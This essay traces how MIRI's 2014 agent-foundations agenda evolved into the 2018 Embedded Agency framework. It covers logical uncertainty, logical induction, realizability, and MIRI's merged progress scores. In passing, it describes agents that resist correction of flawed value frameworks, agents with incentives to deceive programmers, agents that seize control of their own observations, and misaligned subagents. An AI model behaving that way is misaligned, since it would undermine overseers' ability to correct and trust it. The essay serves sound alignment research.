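Soares and Fallenstein state several dependencies among the agenda's problems, most of them on logical uncertainty. The agenda therefore only partly supports the claim, made by the commenter who called the 2018 text a refactoring, that the problems used to look independent.

Soares and Fallenstein write that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary both to formalize naturalized induction and to produce a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. Their reason is that game theory, standard probability theory and other existing tools assume a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses.

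An agent inside a large world can't meet that assumption. Even if the robot in the closed room had an exact description of the room, including its own computer, it wouldn't have time to calculate everything the description implied, so it would still be uncertain about what followed from the facts it knew.

Counterfactuals raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a program's code and input determine that it will print "left." Asking what would happen if it printed "right" means supposing something that logic rules out. Standard probability theory gives this a probability of zero, so it can't help compare the two actions. Soares and Fallenstein add that formalizing a more general theory of counterfactuals seems to require a method for handling logical counterfactuals first. On their account, then, a general theory of good decisions will need results from logical uncertainty.

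Work on logical uncertainty and work on Vingean reflection would each inform the other. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein concede that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building its successors. They give two reasons for studying Vingean reflection anyway. Building a successor is critically important and human reasoning is fallible, so it seems prudent to check the agent's reasoning in that case specifically. The work can also help show what kind of logically uncertain reasoning an agent would need.

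One problem in value specification depends on work in highly reliable agent design. Suppose designers teach an agent values by labeling outcomes as good or bad. If they write the labels in terms of the agent's world-model, the labels might stop making sense when the agent adopts a better model. If they attach the labels to observations instead, the agent has to learn which objects in its model the labels refer to. Soares and Fallenstein think algorithms that can learn this probably require a better understanding of multi-level world-models, and they want those models to be "amenable to ontology identification," a problem they had placed under highly reliable agent design.

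Soares and Fallenstein argue that success at value learning wouldn't guarantee corrigibility. An agent that was uncertain about morality could keep learning values from people, but if the framework it used for learning were flawed, it would have an incentive to resist changes to that framework. Error tolerance affects everything that designers might hope to hand over to AI systems because, they write, no problem can safely be given to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers.

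The commenter's description fits the boundaries between the three parts better than it fits the eight problems of highly reliable agent design, most of which have stated links to one another. But these links only mean that one result depends on another. Soares and Fallenstein don't claim that all the problems come from a single fact about agents. If their agenda has a central problem, it is logical uncertainty, which a reasoner outside its world would also face if it had limited time.

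### Where embeddedness appears

Of the fifteen problem statements, only those for naturalized induction and operator modeling use the word "embedded." The idea appears more often in the surrounding text, where it motivates naturalized induction, decision theory and domesticity, and gives some extra support to logical uncertainty. It has little or no part in the case for Vingean reflection, corrigibility or most of value specification.

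Soares and Fallenstein open the part on reliability with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a search in the real world can use resources its designers left out of their model.

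A page later, the agenda describes an agent "embedded within and computed by" its universe and raises the question of how to formalize the agent's situation. This passage leads into the list of four topics, so embeddedness is part of the introduction to all of them, though the agenda uses it more in some than in others.

Soares and Fallenstein define realistic world-models as the study of agents that learn and pursue goals "while embedded within a physical world." Naturalized induction is entirely about that situation, but ontology identification would also be a problem for an agent outside the world. They introduce ontology identification by discussing a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores agents on how well they earn rewards in many environments. They argue that the measure would be inadequate even if one ignored the separation of agent from environment,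 because the rewards depend on what the agent observes, and an agent that seized control of its own observations could score very well. A better measure would have to depend on what happened in the environment, so somebody would have to find the diamonds, or whatever else people cared about, in a mathematical description of it.

Decision theory is more closely connected to embedded agency. Soares and Fallenstein ask for the best action "given a description of an environment and an agent embedded within." AIXI can easily compare actions by putting a different one into its formula and running the same program again. But if a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic environment, the description of the environment already determines what the agent will do. There is no separate input to change, so comparing actions requires defining what it would mean for the agent to choose differently.

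A footnote to this topic comes closest to the later framing. The main text describes two identical agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the footnote, Soares and Fallenstein explain why they don't mind whether the subject is called decision theory or game theory. They want a procedure that finds the best action in every setting, "even when there is no clear demarcation between 'agent' and 'environment.'" They thus give up the assumption of a fixed boundary in general terms, though the footnote is meant to settle a question of terminology.

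The main example of logical uncertainty is a closed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner outside the box may know the machine's exact design and still be unable to work out where the ball will come out. Limited deductive ability is therefore enough to create logical uncertainty, even for a reasoner that is not part of the environment it is reasoning about. Soares and Fallenstein add that when an agent is a subprocess of its environment, reasoning about that environment "is inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty," so an embedded agent cannot avoid it.

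The section on Vingean reflection starts from the idea that people may build a generally intelligent system that goes on to create a superintelligent one, or to become one. An agent can modify itself only if it can reach its own machinery, which Alexei can't do, but the section doesn't include that argument or use the word "embedded." The bibliography does list a 2014 conference paper by the same authors on "Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence," so they had already connected self-modification with embeddedness elsewhere.

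The argument for corrigibility is that an agent by default has an incentive to preserve its current preferences, even when they conflict with its programmers' intentions. Embeddedness comes up in error tolerance as part of the problem of domesticity. Soares and Fallenstein ask how one could tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its RAM is physical, and how it could be allowed to use its own hardware without also being allowed to turn its motherboard into a radio. They add that an agent also affects the world by influencing its programmers. In Soares's Heating Up game, the robot's thinking similarly affects the room by giving off heat.

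In value specification, the main obstacle is that human intentions are vague and depend on context. Embeddedness appears only in operator modeling, where it applies to the human operator. A good model must eventually be able to represent the operator "as a subsystem embedded within the larger world." Soares and Fallenstein consider inverse reinforcement learning a good start, but they describe it as assuming that the operator maximizes a reward defined over observations. That is close to treating the operator as AIXI, so the model of the operator would also have to drop dualism.

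### The original and the retitled version

Both versions have the report number 2014–8. The web page that collects Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and its supporting papers also dates the retitled version 2014, so a quotation with that date may come from either text. The retitled version became a chapter in the 2017 Springer anthology *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.

MIRI's machine-learning agenda, "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems," prompted the new title. The old title would also have suited that program. On the agenda's web page, "agent foundations" means the basic concepts and theory most likely to help engineers build beneficial systems.

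Soares and Fallenstein originally titled their section on values "The Value Learning Problem" and later renamed it "Value Specification." The new title matches the opening question about how to specify good goals formally. It also suits normative uncertainty better, since an agent can't simply learn an answer its teachers don't have. They changed little in the section itself, where they still argue that agents will have to learn values because nobody can write them all down. The supporting paper kept the title *The Value Learning Problem*.

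The discussion at the end changed much more. The original had five subsections there, most of them answering skeptical questions such as what would happen if the work proved irrelevant. The retitled version keeps only two and moves the criteria for choosing problems to the introduction, under the heading "Why These Problems?" Topics must be tractable, uncrowded, specifically useful for alignment and unsafe to leave to AI systems.

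Soares and Fallenstein later made several claims more cautious. They first wrote that their theoretical advances would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, then changed this to "markedly easier." They had called it crucial in safety-critical applications "that the theory come first," but narrowed this to "certain theoretical insights." They removed a comparison between reluctance to start early and a cognitive bias. They also added that it was less clear whether researchers could fully solve the problems than whether they could make progress on them.

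They also cut an objection and their answer to it. The objection was that one could build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where people trust those decisions, and let it develop a better decision theory. They had answered that people didn't yet know enough even for this indirect approach.

In the original discussion, Soares and Fallenstein said their agenda aimed at understanding the problems "faced by an intelligent system embedded within reality." This summary was close to the 2018 one and described the whole agenda, including corrigibility and values, almost four years before Demski and Garrabrant's series. In the retitled version, the corresponding sentence refers to problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" and doesn't mention the agent's place in the world. The other passages about embeddedness survived, and Soares and Fallenstein may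 only have wanted a plainer description for a wider audience.

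## How six topics became four between 2015 and 2018

MIRI used the topics of the 2014 agenda to evaluate its research. For each year from 2015 to 2017, Soares forecast how much progress MIRI's researchers would make in each area, and MIRI later published the forecasts next to the results. The categories in these reviews began to differ from the agenda's more than two years before Embedded Agency appeared.

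MIRI's *2015 in review* (July 2016) made the first, small change by giving logical uncertainty and naturalized induction a single heading and a single score, which left five scores for the agenda's six topics. Naturalized induction represents the whole topic of realistic world-models, and ontology identification, the other problem in that topic, disappears from the headings. MIRI didn't explain the merger, but one of its main results for the year, reflective oracles, applied to both problems. MIRI counted reflective oracles as progress in logical uncertainty and also called them a step toward naturalized induction, because they need no special distinction between agent and environment.

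### The regrouping of March 2018

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, dated March 31, 2018, announced a much larger change. Garrabrant, who had taken over the forecasts from Soares, divided MIRI's alignment research into four topics and a category for everything else.

| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Category in the reviews of 2015 and 2016 | Category from March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Embedded world-models |
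| Logical uncertainty | Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | Robust delegation (most of it) |
| Error tolerance | Error tolerance | Robust delegation (most of it) |
| Value specification | Value specification | Robust delegation (most of it) |
| None | None | Subsystem alignment |
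| None | None | Other |

"Most of it" appears in the table because MIRI said it had moved most, not all, of the problems it was working on in those three areas. Multi-level world-models, for example, came under value specification in 2014 and under embedded world-models in 2018. "Other" was mainly for work on MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda that had little connection with agent foundations.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) dates Garrabrant's new division of the topics to 2017 and says they were "refactored," much as a commenter described the 2018 series as a refactoring. In March 2017 Soares was still forecasting under the old headings, though MIRI acknowledged in its *2017 Updates and Strategy* that two lines of work fitted them badly. These were the machine-learning agenda and research by Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Garrabrant on how reasoning procedures like Solomonoff induction could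 give rise to subagents with the wrong goals. A year later, both could be placed in the new categories.

Embeddedness had only a small role in the March scheme. Of MIRI's four definitions, only the one for world-models mentions the agent's place in the world. It describes the topic as modeling large physical environments "that lack a sharp agent/environment boundary." Decision theory deals with the consequences of different decisions, robust delegation covers building highly capable agents that one can trust with a task, and subsystem alignment concerns keeping the parts of a system from working against each other. MIRI published the four topics in March as a list, like the agenda's six, and presented the idea that connects them only in the autumn.

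### What the merger did to the progress scores

MIRI rates progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). The March post lists scores under both the old and the new headings, so readers can see how merging the topics affected them. In each pair in the table below, the first number is the score MIRI expected and the second is the score it gave itself afterwards.

| Category | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
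|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Robust delegation, merging the three rows above | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |

In 2016 MIRI expected little from Vingean reflection and more from error tolerance and value specification. Vingean reflection scored three points above its forecast that year, error tolerance two points below, and value specification one point below. The merged heading has an expected score of 3 and an actual score of 4 for the same year, a one-point difference that hides the errors in the three separate forecasts.

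This happens because the largest result in a category determines its score, so a merged category gets the highest of the scores it combines. For 2016, the expected scores were 1, 3 and 3, which merge to 3, and the actual scores were 4, 1 and 2, which merge to 4. Soares had used this rule for his 2017 forecasts, where MIRI explained that ten modest results in a year would score the same as one, and that three "limited" scores didn't add up to a "modest" one. Averaging would have been even more flattering, making the forecast look perfect, because the expected and actual scores both average 7/3.

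MIRI warned readers that the new categories could give a wrong impression of its accuracy and said that 2016 should count as "multiple prediction failures." It also printed the scores under the old headings.

The rule also hides weak areas. Robust delegation has the same score as Vingean reflection in all three years. Error tolerance and value specification never scored above 2, but a reader who saw only the merged row would think work on correction and values was going well.

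Every 4 and 5 in the old categories belongs either to logical uncertainty and naturalized induction or to Vingean reflection. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, contributed to both. It is a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. According to *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI had planned to spend less time on Vingean reflection because it had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and thought it needed other tools first. Logical induction turned out to be such a tool, and it solved several "tiling" problems, which concern how an agent can trust successors that reason the way it does. MIRI took this as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to other puzzles about intelligence, which agrees with the dependencies in the 2014 agenda. It reported further progress on tiling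 in 2017.

MIRI made less progress than planned on error tolerance and value specification in 2016, even though it had meant to give them more attention. It explained that the work was still very preliminary and that its researchers had spent a lot of time writing up results and proposals. After a similar disappointment in 2015, MIRI had wondered whether corrigibility was harder than it had thought, or whether areas like logical uncertainty needed more progress first. The regrouping put the two areas with the lowest scores under robust delegation, along with one of the two most successful areas. Nothing suggests that Garrabrant did this to improve the scores, and MIRI's warning counts against that explanation. But the merged scores can't show whether robust delegation as a whole was advancing.

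These are also MIRI's assessments of its own work, and they leave out research that it didn't expect to make public soon. The 2017 review gives the forecast for world-models in 2016 as 3, apparently by mistake, since the review of 2016 and the March post both give the equivalent of 5.

MIRI completed only one year of forecasts under the new headings. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), embedded world-models scored 1 against an expected 3, decision theory 2 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Subsystem alignment scored 2, as Garrabrant had predicted. In 2017, Eisenstat had found a new way to handle one of the basic problems behind logical induction, but the write-up appeared in 2018. Garrabrant rated the result a 2 and counted it toward 2017. If he had counted it toward 2018, embedded world-models would have scored 2.

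MIRI cautioned that the scores were not a good measure of its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it found it hard to know what it would disclose.

### From "naturalized" to "embedded"

The March post originally called the first topic "naturalized world-models." MIRI changed this to "embedded world-models" on November 23, 2018, to match a change in Garrabrant's terminology. It also updated the category names in its review of 2017. The word "embedded" in the current versions of these documents is therefore not evidence that MIRI was using it for the topic in 2017 or early 2018.

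The older word, "naturalized", goes back at least to Bensinger's 2013 posts on naturalized induction. People around MIRI also applied it to agents, contrasting "naturalized" agents with "Cartesian" ones. The *Agent foundations* page on Issawiki, a personal wiki, lists "naturalized agency" as the old term for embedded agency. This secondary evidence fits the edit to the March post, but it doesn't establish who introduced the phrase or how widely people used it.

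"Embedded" wasn't a new word either. The 2014 agenda used it, and MIRI's bibliography for the series includes "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence," a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that is older than Bensinger's posts. MIRI gave no reason for the change in its note about the edit. One practical advantage is that "embedded world-models" is harder than "naturalized world-models" to confuse with naturalized induction, which is only one of the problems in that topic.

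Most readers first saw the new name in the series itself. In late 2018 Demski and Garrabrant published the hand-drawn posts on the AI Alignment Forum and the longer written version on MIRI's blog, then combined the whole text into a single post. That November, MIRI (2018) announced that the series was complete and called it the "new core introductory resource" for its Agent Foundations research. The paper appeared on the public archive arXiv in February 2019.

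Demski and Garrabrant later added a section on self-reference to the text and slightly expanded the discussion of logical uncertainty and the opening of the part on robust delegation. Because of these changes and a larger update in August 2020, a passage in the current text may not have been in the 2018 version.

### Emmy

The opening post contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, an embedded agent who is "playing real life." Emmy has no fixed channels through which to interact with the world, she is smaller than the world, she can think about and change herself, and she is made of parts that are the same kind of thing as the rest of her environment. Demski and Garrabrant derive one topic from each of these four properties.

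Decision theory is a problem for Emmy because she has no fixed channels. Alexei can compare the results of different button presses, but Emmy's choice is one of the facts about the world she is reasoning about, so she has the difficulty comparing actions that the 2014 agenda had already described. If Emmy and another robot of her model run the same program and have had the same experiences, she also has to decide whether to reason as if she controls one robot or both.

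The problem of embedded world-models arises because Emmy is smaller than her environment. Like the robot in the closed room, she can't store a complete and accurate model of even one possible world. If she discarded every model that made a mistake, as Solomonoff's predictor does, she would eventually have none left, so she needs another way to learn from what she observes.

Robust delegation is a problem because Emmy can change herself. If she learns, rebuilds herself or makes a more intelligent successor, she has to trust something whose thinking she can't fully check. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the initial agent has all the power in one sense, since it decides what to build, but the successor's much greater intelligence gives it all the power in another. The successor's problem is to respect the goals of an agent that is easy to manipulate and may describe the world in the wrong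 terms.

Subsystem alignment is a problem because Emmy is made of parts, which may pursue different goals. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subagent whose only goal is to make money. The subagent might suggest plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world. Emmy could also create such a subagent by accident. If she searches through enough possible solutions to a problem, some may be agents with their own goals.

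### How well the topics follow from the properties

Demski and Garrabrant tell readers not to treat the four properties as a partition, because they are entangled. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts. And if the world is large enough compared with Emmy, it may contain copies of her, in which case she no longer has well-defined channels. Demski and Garrabrant write that they use the properties to "inspire" a division into topics, but Garrabrant had already made that division by the end of 2017. He may have had the properties in mind then, but in the published record they appear later, as an explanation of the four headings.

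One way to test the explanation is to give Alexei Emmy's properties one at a time and see which problems he acquires.

Decision theory passes this test best. If Alexei keeps his enormous mind but becomes part of the game, a complete description of the game includes his next move. More intelligence won't help him compare that move with the alternatives, because the better he understands the game, the more certain he is of what he will do. The difficulty therefore comes from losing his separate input. Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem of copies to a different source, the size of the world. MIRI's March definitions had also put the missing boundary between agent and environment under world-models, whereas in the series it is the main source of the problems in decision theory.

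Only some of the world-models problems come from the agent being smaller than its world. Suppose Alexei stays outside the game but the game becomes too large for his mind. He will then have no completely accurate hypothesis, and he won't be able to work out everything that follows from what he knows. But he still won't face the problem of naturalized induction, because he isn't in the world he is trying to predict. An agent of any size can also face an ontological crisis, in which the things it values turn out not to exist in its improved model of the world. Even if the game fit in his mind, Alexei could discover that it doesn't contain the objects he had been trying to collect.

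The anvil problem is even harder to place. An anvil can destroy Emmy because she is made of the same stuff as her environment, and the series derives subsystem alignment from that property. But getting an agent to understand that it can be destroyed is a problem of naturalized induction, which belongs under world models. Being "made of parts" means both that the world can damage Emmy's components and that those components can conflict with each other, and subsystem alignment is mainly about the conflict.

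Robust delegation can also arise without self-modification. If the game is too hard for Alexei, he can hand the controller to a better player, but he must then explain what he wants and trust that player to do it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that for an embedded agent this is not very different from trusting its future self, because its future self is just another part of the environment. In the longer text, they also trace the topic to the size of the world, which may require an agent to become more capable, and to the agent being made of parts, which lets it do so.

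Of the four topics, subsystem alignment depends least on the agent being inside its world. In 2017 Taylor, Eisenstat and Garrabrant worried that Solomonoff induction itself could produce misaligned subagents, even though Solomonoff's predictor is a standard example of a reasoner outside its environment. Being outside the game would therefore not protect Alexei. He avoids the problem only because Demski and Garrabrant let him treat himself as indivisible, and an agent outside its world could still have parts.

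Some problems fit under more than one heading in MIRI's own documents. The March post lists updatelessness, the approach behind updateless decision theory, as a central problem of decision theory. MIRI's bibliography lists Garrabrant's 2017 post "Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem" under robust delegation. Updatelessness involves delegation because an updateless agent's earlier, less informed self chooses on behalf of its later, better informed one. The March post also assigns reflective stability to decision theory, while the later text treats the stability of a self-improving agent's goals as a form of robust delegation.

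## World-models and logical uncertainty merged into one topic

The 2018 heading "embedded world-models" covers two topics from the 2014 agenda, realistic world-models and logical uncertainty. It isn't obvious why they belong together, since a reasoner outside the Rube Goldberg box can be logically uncertain too. MIRI had also made much more progress on logical uncertainty than on realistic world-models. In its review of 2016, MIRI called logical induction possibly its most significant technical result so far, and it had nothing similar to report on naturalized induction.

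### Knowing the machine but not the output

Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be uncertain about which machine is in the closed box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine's design also knows where the ball will come out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how much probability theory assumes about a reasoner. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. In probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A reasoner that obeys the theory must therefore be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

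Soares and Fallenstein suggested letting the reasoner assign some probability to logically impossible worlds, such as one where the ball comes out of the wrong chute. They posed the problem for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. That language contains a sentence that is true exactly when the ball comes out of the top chute.

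This left them with the problem of impossible possibilities, or which impossible worlds the reasoner should treat as possible. A reasoner that allowed every way of labeling sentences true or false could believe an obvious contradiction, but one that allowed only consistent labelings would first have to find every hidden contradiction, which would take too long. Their answer was to allow any labeling that looks consistent so far and discard it once a contradiction turns up.

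The reasoner also needs starting probabilities for these labelings, and choosing them is the problem of logical priors. Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, so there are many ways to complete it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior that gives these completions some probability and that a computer could approximate. Hutter and three coauthors had published an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer could approximate it. It wasn't clear which properties a prior should or could have.

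### Logical induction

In late 2015 MIRI's researchers divided the problem differently. According to MIRI, they wanted probabilities that respect known logical relationships. For example, if a computation can't output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone runs it. They also wanted probabilities that follow statistical patterns, so that a reasoner that has seen enough digits of π expects as many 8s as 3s, even without a proof. They found a separate algorithm for each goal. The two algorithms seemed incompatible, but logical induction achieves both goals.

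A logical inductor assigns a price to every sentence each day. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces theorems. By day $n$, it might have produced everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters.

The inductor faces traders, which are programs that issue orders to buy and sell shares. A trader's orders for day $n$ can depend on all the prices up to that day. The trader must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to produce its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

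To define success for a trader, let $D_n$ be the theorems known by day $n$ and $T_i$ the trader's orders on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. The theorems in $D_n$ rule out some ways of labeling sentences true or false. Each labeling $W$ that remains gives the trader's cash and shares a value. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values,

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n\Big\},$$

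has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe exploitation as unbounded profit with finite risk tolerance.

Suppose a program prints 0 on every input, and the deductive process proves this one input at a time, long after the inductor has to price each case. If the inductor kept pricing every such sentence at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect \$1 and buy another. The trader would never risk more than 60 cents at a time, and its total profit would grow by 40 cents with each proof, without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep its prices there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns the pattern and prices new cases close to \$1 well before the proofs arrive.

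Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. Without this rule, some sentences would have no safe price. For example, a sentence might state that its own price is below 50 cents. At any lower price it is true and worth \$1, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worthless. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would therefore profit at any price. Under the rule, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must stop trading somewhere in between, and their algorithm looks for such prices. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

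"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that people wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm was designed to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the paper proves that ten more follow. In the limit, the inductor's beliefs are fully consistent. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the probability it gives to a 7 in the $n$th place approaches 10% as $n$ grows. It learns what its own current beliefs are, and it expects its future beliefs to be more accurate. Given unlimited computing time, it also predicts sequences of data at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, apart from a fixed amount of error.

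The algorithm lacks three of the seventeen properties. It is not efficient, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about. It also doesn't meet the logician Haim Gaifman's 1964 condition that a reasoner which has seen every instance of a general claim hold should become certain of the claim. Sawin and Demski had shown that no computable method can meet this condition while also being approximately consistent and never becoming certain of a claim without proof. If a general claim is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will remain uncertain of it however many instances it checks.

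The outcome is unclear for the last two properties. One is giving sensible answers about logically impossible suppositions, which matters for decision theory. The other is letting old evidence support a new theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days would not stop the market from meeting the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine what the inductor believes on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical."

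### Whether success made the heading unnecessary

Logical induction comes close to answering both of the 2014 questions. In the limit, the inductor's beliefs form a probability distribution over complete theories. A computer can approximate this distribution, which can give nonzero probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for these properties, though they hadn't settled what else would make a prior satisfactory.

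MIRI never gave this success as a reason for dropping the heading, so the connection is an inference, though the timing allows it. The July 2016 review that put logical uncertainty and naturalized induction under one heading came two months before the paper on logical induction, but it already mentioned "soon-to-be-announced" progress on combining the two algorithms. The result also made the boundary between the topics less natural, because a single method could now predict both mathematics and observations. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA* (2016), an online question session that October, Soares recalled naming five big problems a year earlier, with logical uncertainty and induction from inside an environment as separate items. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five.

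But MIRI did not consider the problem solved. In March 2018 it still listed logical uncertainty first among the central examples of the new topic, and one of the three recent works it cited there has "logical uncertainty" in its title. Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction "an early attempt" and give logical uncertainty its own section, which they don't do for naturalized induction. Success may have made the merger easier, but their text contains a better reason for it, based on realizability.

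### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that an agent's prior gives some probability to the environment producing its observations. The 2014 agenda doesn't include a problem by that name, and MIRI didn't list realizability among its central examples in March 2018. It is the first world-model problem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss in the current text of Embedded Agency.

They begin with what an agent can do without it. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gives to the data $e$. A Bayesian agent predicts with the weighted mixture $M$ of all its hypotheses. The mixture includes $h$ with weight $\pi(h)$, so

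$$M(e)=\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,h'(e)\;\ge\;\pi(h)\,h(e),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \log\frac{1}{M(e)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{h(e)}+\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

A standard measure of a predictor's loss, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it assigned to what was observed. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1,024 and loses 500 bits over a thousand observations. The mixture then loses at most 510 bits. Even after a million observations, its total loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most 10 bits, whether or not any hypothesis is true.

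This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one time in three or two times in three, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favor of two in three, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the agent is confident at odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin favors heads, and it is just as confident of the opposite whenever tails are ten ahead. With a fair coin, both situations recur forever.

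The bound still holds, because the agent never falls more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. But each hypothesis loses on average about 0.085 more bits per toss than a forecaster who always says 50%, and in the long run so does the agent. It also keeps assigning nearly 67% probability to one side when the real frequency is 50%. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, an agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

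Acting well is harder than predicting because a choice between actions also depends on predictions about the action not taken, and the bound covers only errors on observations that arrive. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. One shows that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if Solomonoff's distribution really does generate the environment. Demski and Garrabrant regard this result as little more than AIXI's definition. Another applies to a modified AIXI that partly randomizes its actions, and only in environments that a program with access to random bits could produce.

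Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI's theory describes rationality only for an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. They are not worried that the universe might be uncomputable. Soares's robot has the same size problem even in a computable room, because none of its thousand candidate programs matches the room.

Building a world-model involves logical uncertainty because even a robot that knew the exact laws of its room couldn't work out most of their consequences. To use Bayes's rule, the robot needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the next observation. If it can't work out what a set of laws implies for its camera at noon, it can't tell whether the picture it receives then is evidence for or against those laws.

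In mathematics, no computable prior contains a correct hypothesis, because by Gödel's theorem no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent updates such a prior on each new theorem, its beliefs swing back and forth, much like those of the agent with two wrong ideas about a coin. Logical induction avoids this partly because a trader can bet on only the few sentences where it detects a mistake, whereas a program in Solomonoff's theory must predict every bit.

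Soares and Fallenstein wrote that naturalized induction would need a theory of logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant treat logical uncertainty as one of the ways an agent's hypotheses fail to fully capture the world, which places it under world-models.

### The map that changes the road

Even a model large enough to describe the world can be wrong if the world responds to it. In a section they added later, Demski and Garrabrant imagine drawing a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, even if the mapmaker has unlimited paper.

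The same situation arises in games. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win can't both predict each other better than chance. The Nash equilibrium resolves this by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3, but it assumes that the players already know each other's strategies. To learn an opponent's strategy, a player needs a prior that gives the true strategy some probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth.

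A grain of truth is the same condition as realizability, but it is harder to satisfy in games because each player's strategy depends on what the other player believes. This dependence can make the assumption inconsistent, whereas in ordinary machine learning it may be false but is still consistent. Reflective oracles remove the inconsistency, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

### Where the older problems went

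| Problem in the 2014 agenda | Place in 2014 | What became of it in Embedded Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | First problem on the list | Sixth of seven items under world-models |
| Ontology identification | Realistic world-models | Ontological crises |
| Impossible possibilities, logical priors | Logical uncertainty | A single item, logical uncertainty |
| Multi-level world-models | Value specification | Multi-level models, under world-models |
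| None | None | Realizability, high-level models and anthropic reasoning |

Naturalized induction lost the most prominence. When Demski and Garrabrant first introduce world-models, they name logical uncertainty, multi-level modeling and ontological crises as major open problems, but not naturalized induction. They give it a few paragraphs near the end of their discussion of high-level models, where they define it as learning world-models that include oneself. They mention bridge hypotheses but doubt that these are the right structure, since they don't imagine babies learning that way. They also think it may be strange for each hypothesis to describe the world as if from outside.

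The 2014 agenda treated ontology identification as a translation problem, while "Embedded Agency" described it as a crisis an agent faces when a better model of the world turns out not to contain what the agent values. The idea wasn't new in 2018. Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out that atoms might be much harder to find in a model that used quantum physics, and both texts cite Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on such crises.

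Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people mostly keep their values when physicists revise the theory of matter because everything people value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. This wouldn't help Soares's diamond maximizer, whose goal is defined by the arrangement of atoms. It also wouldn't help if the high-level model itself changed radically, a case they leave open in a footnote.

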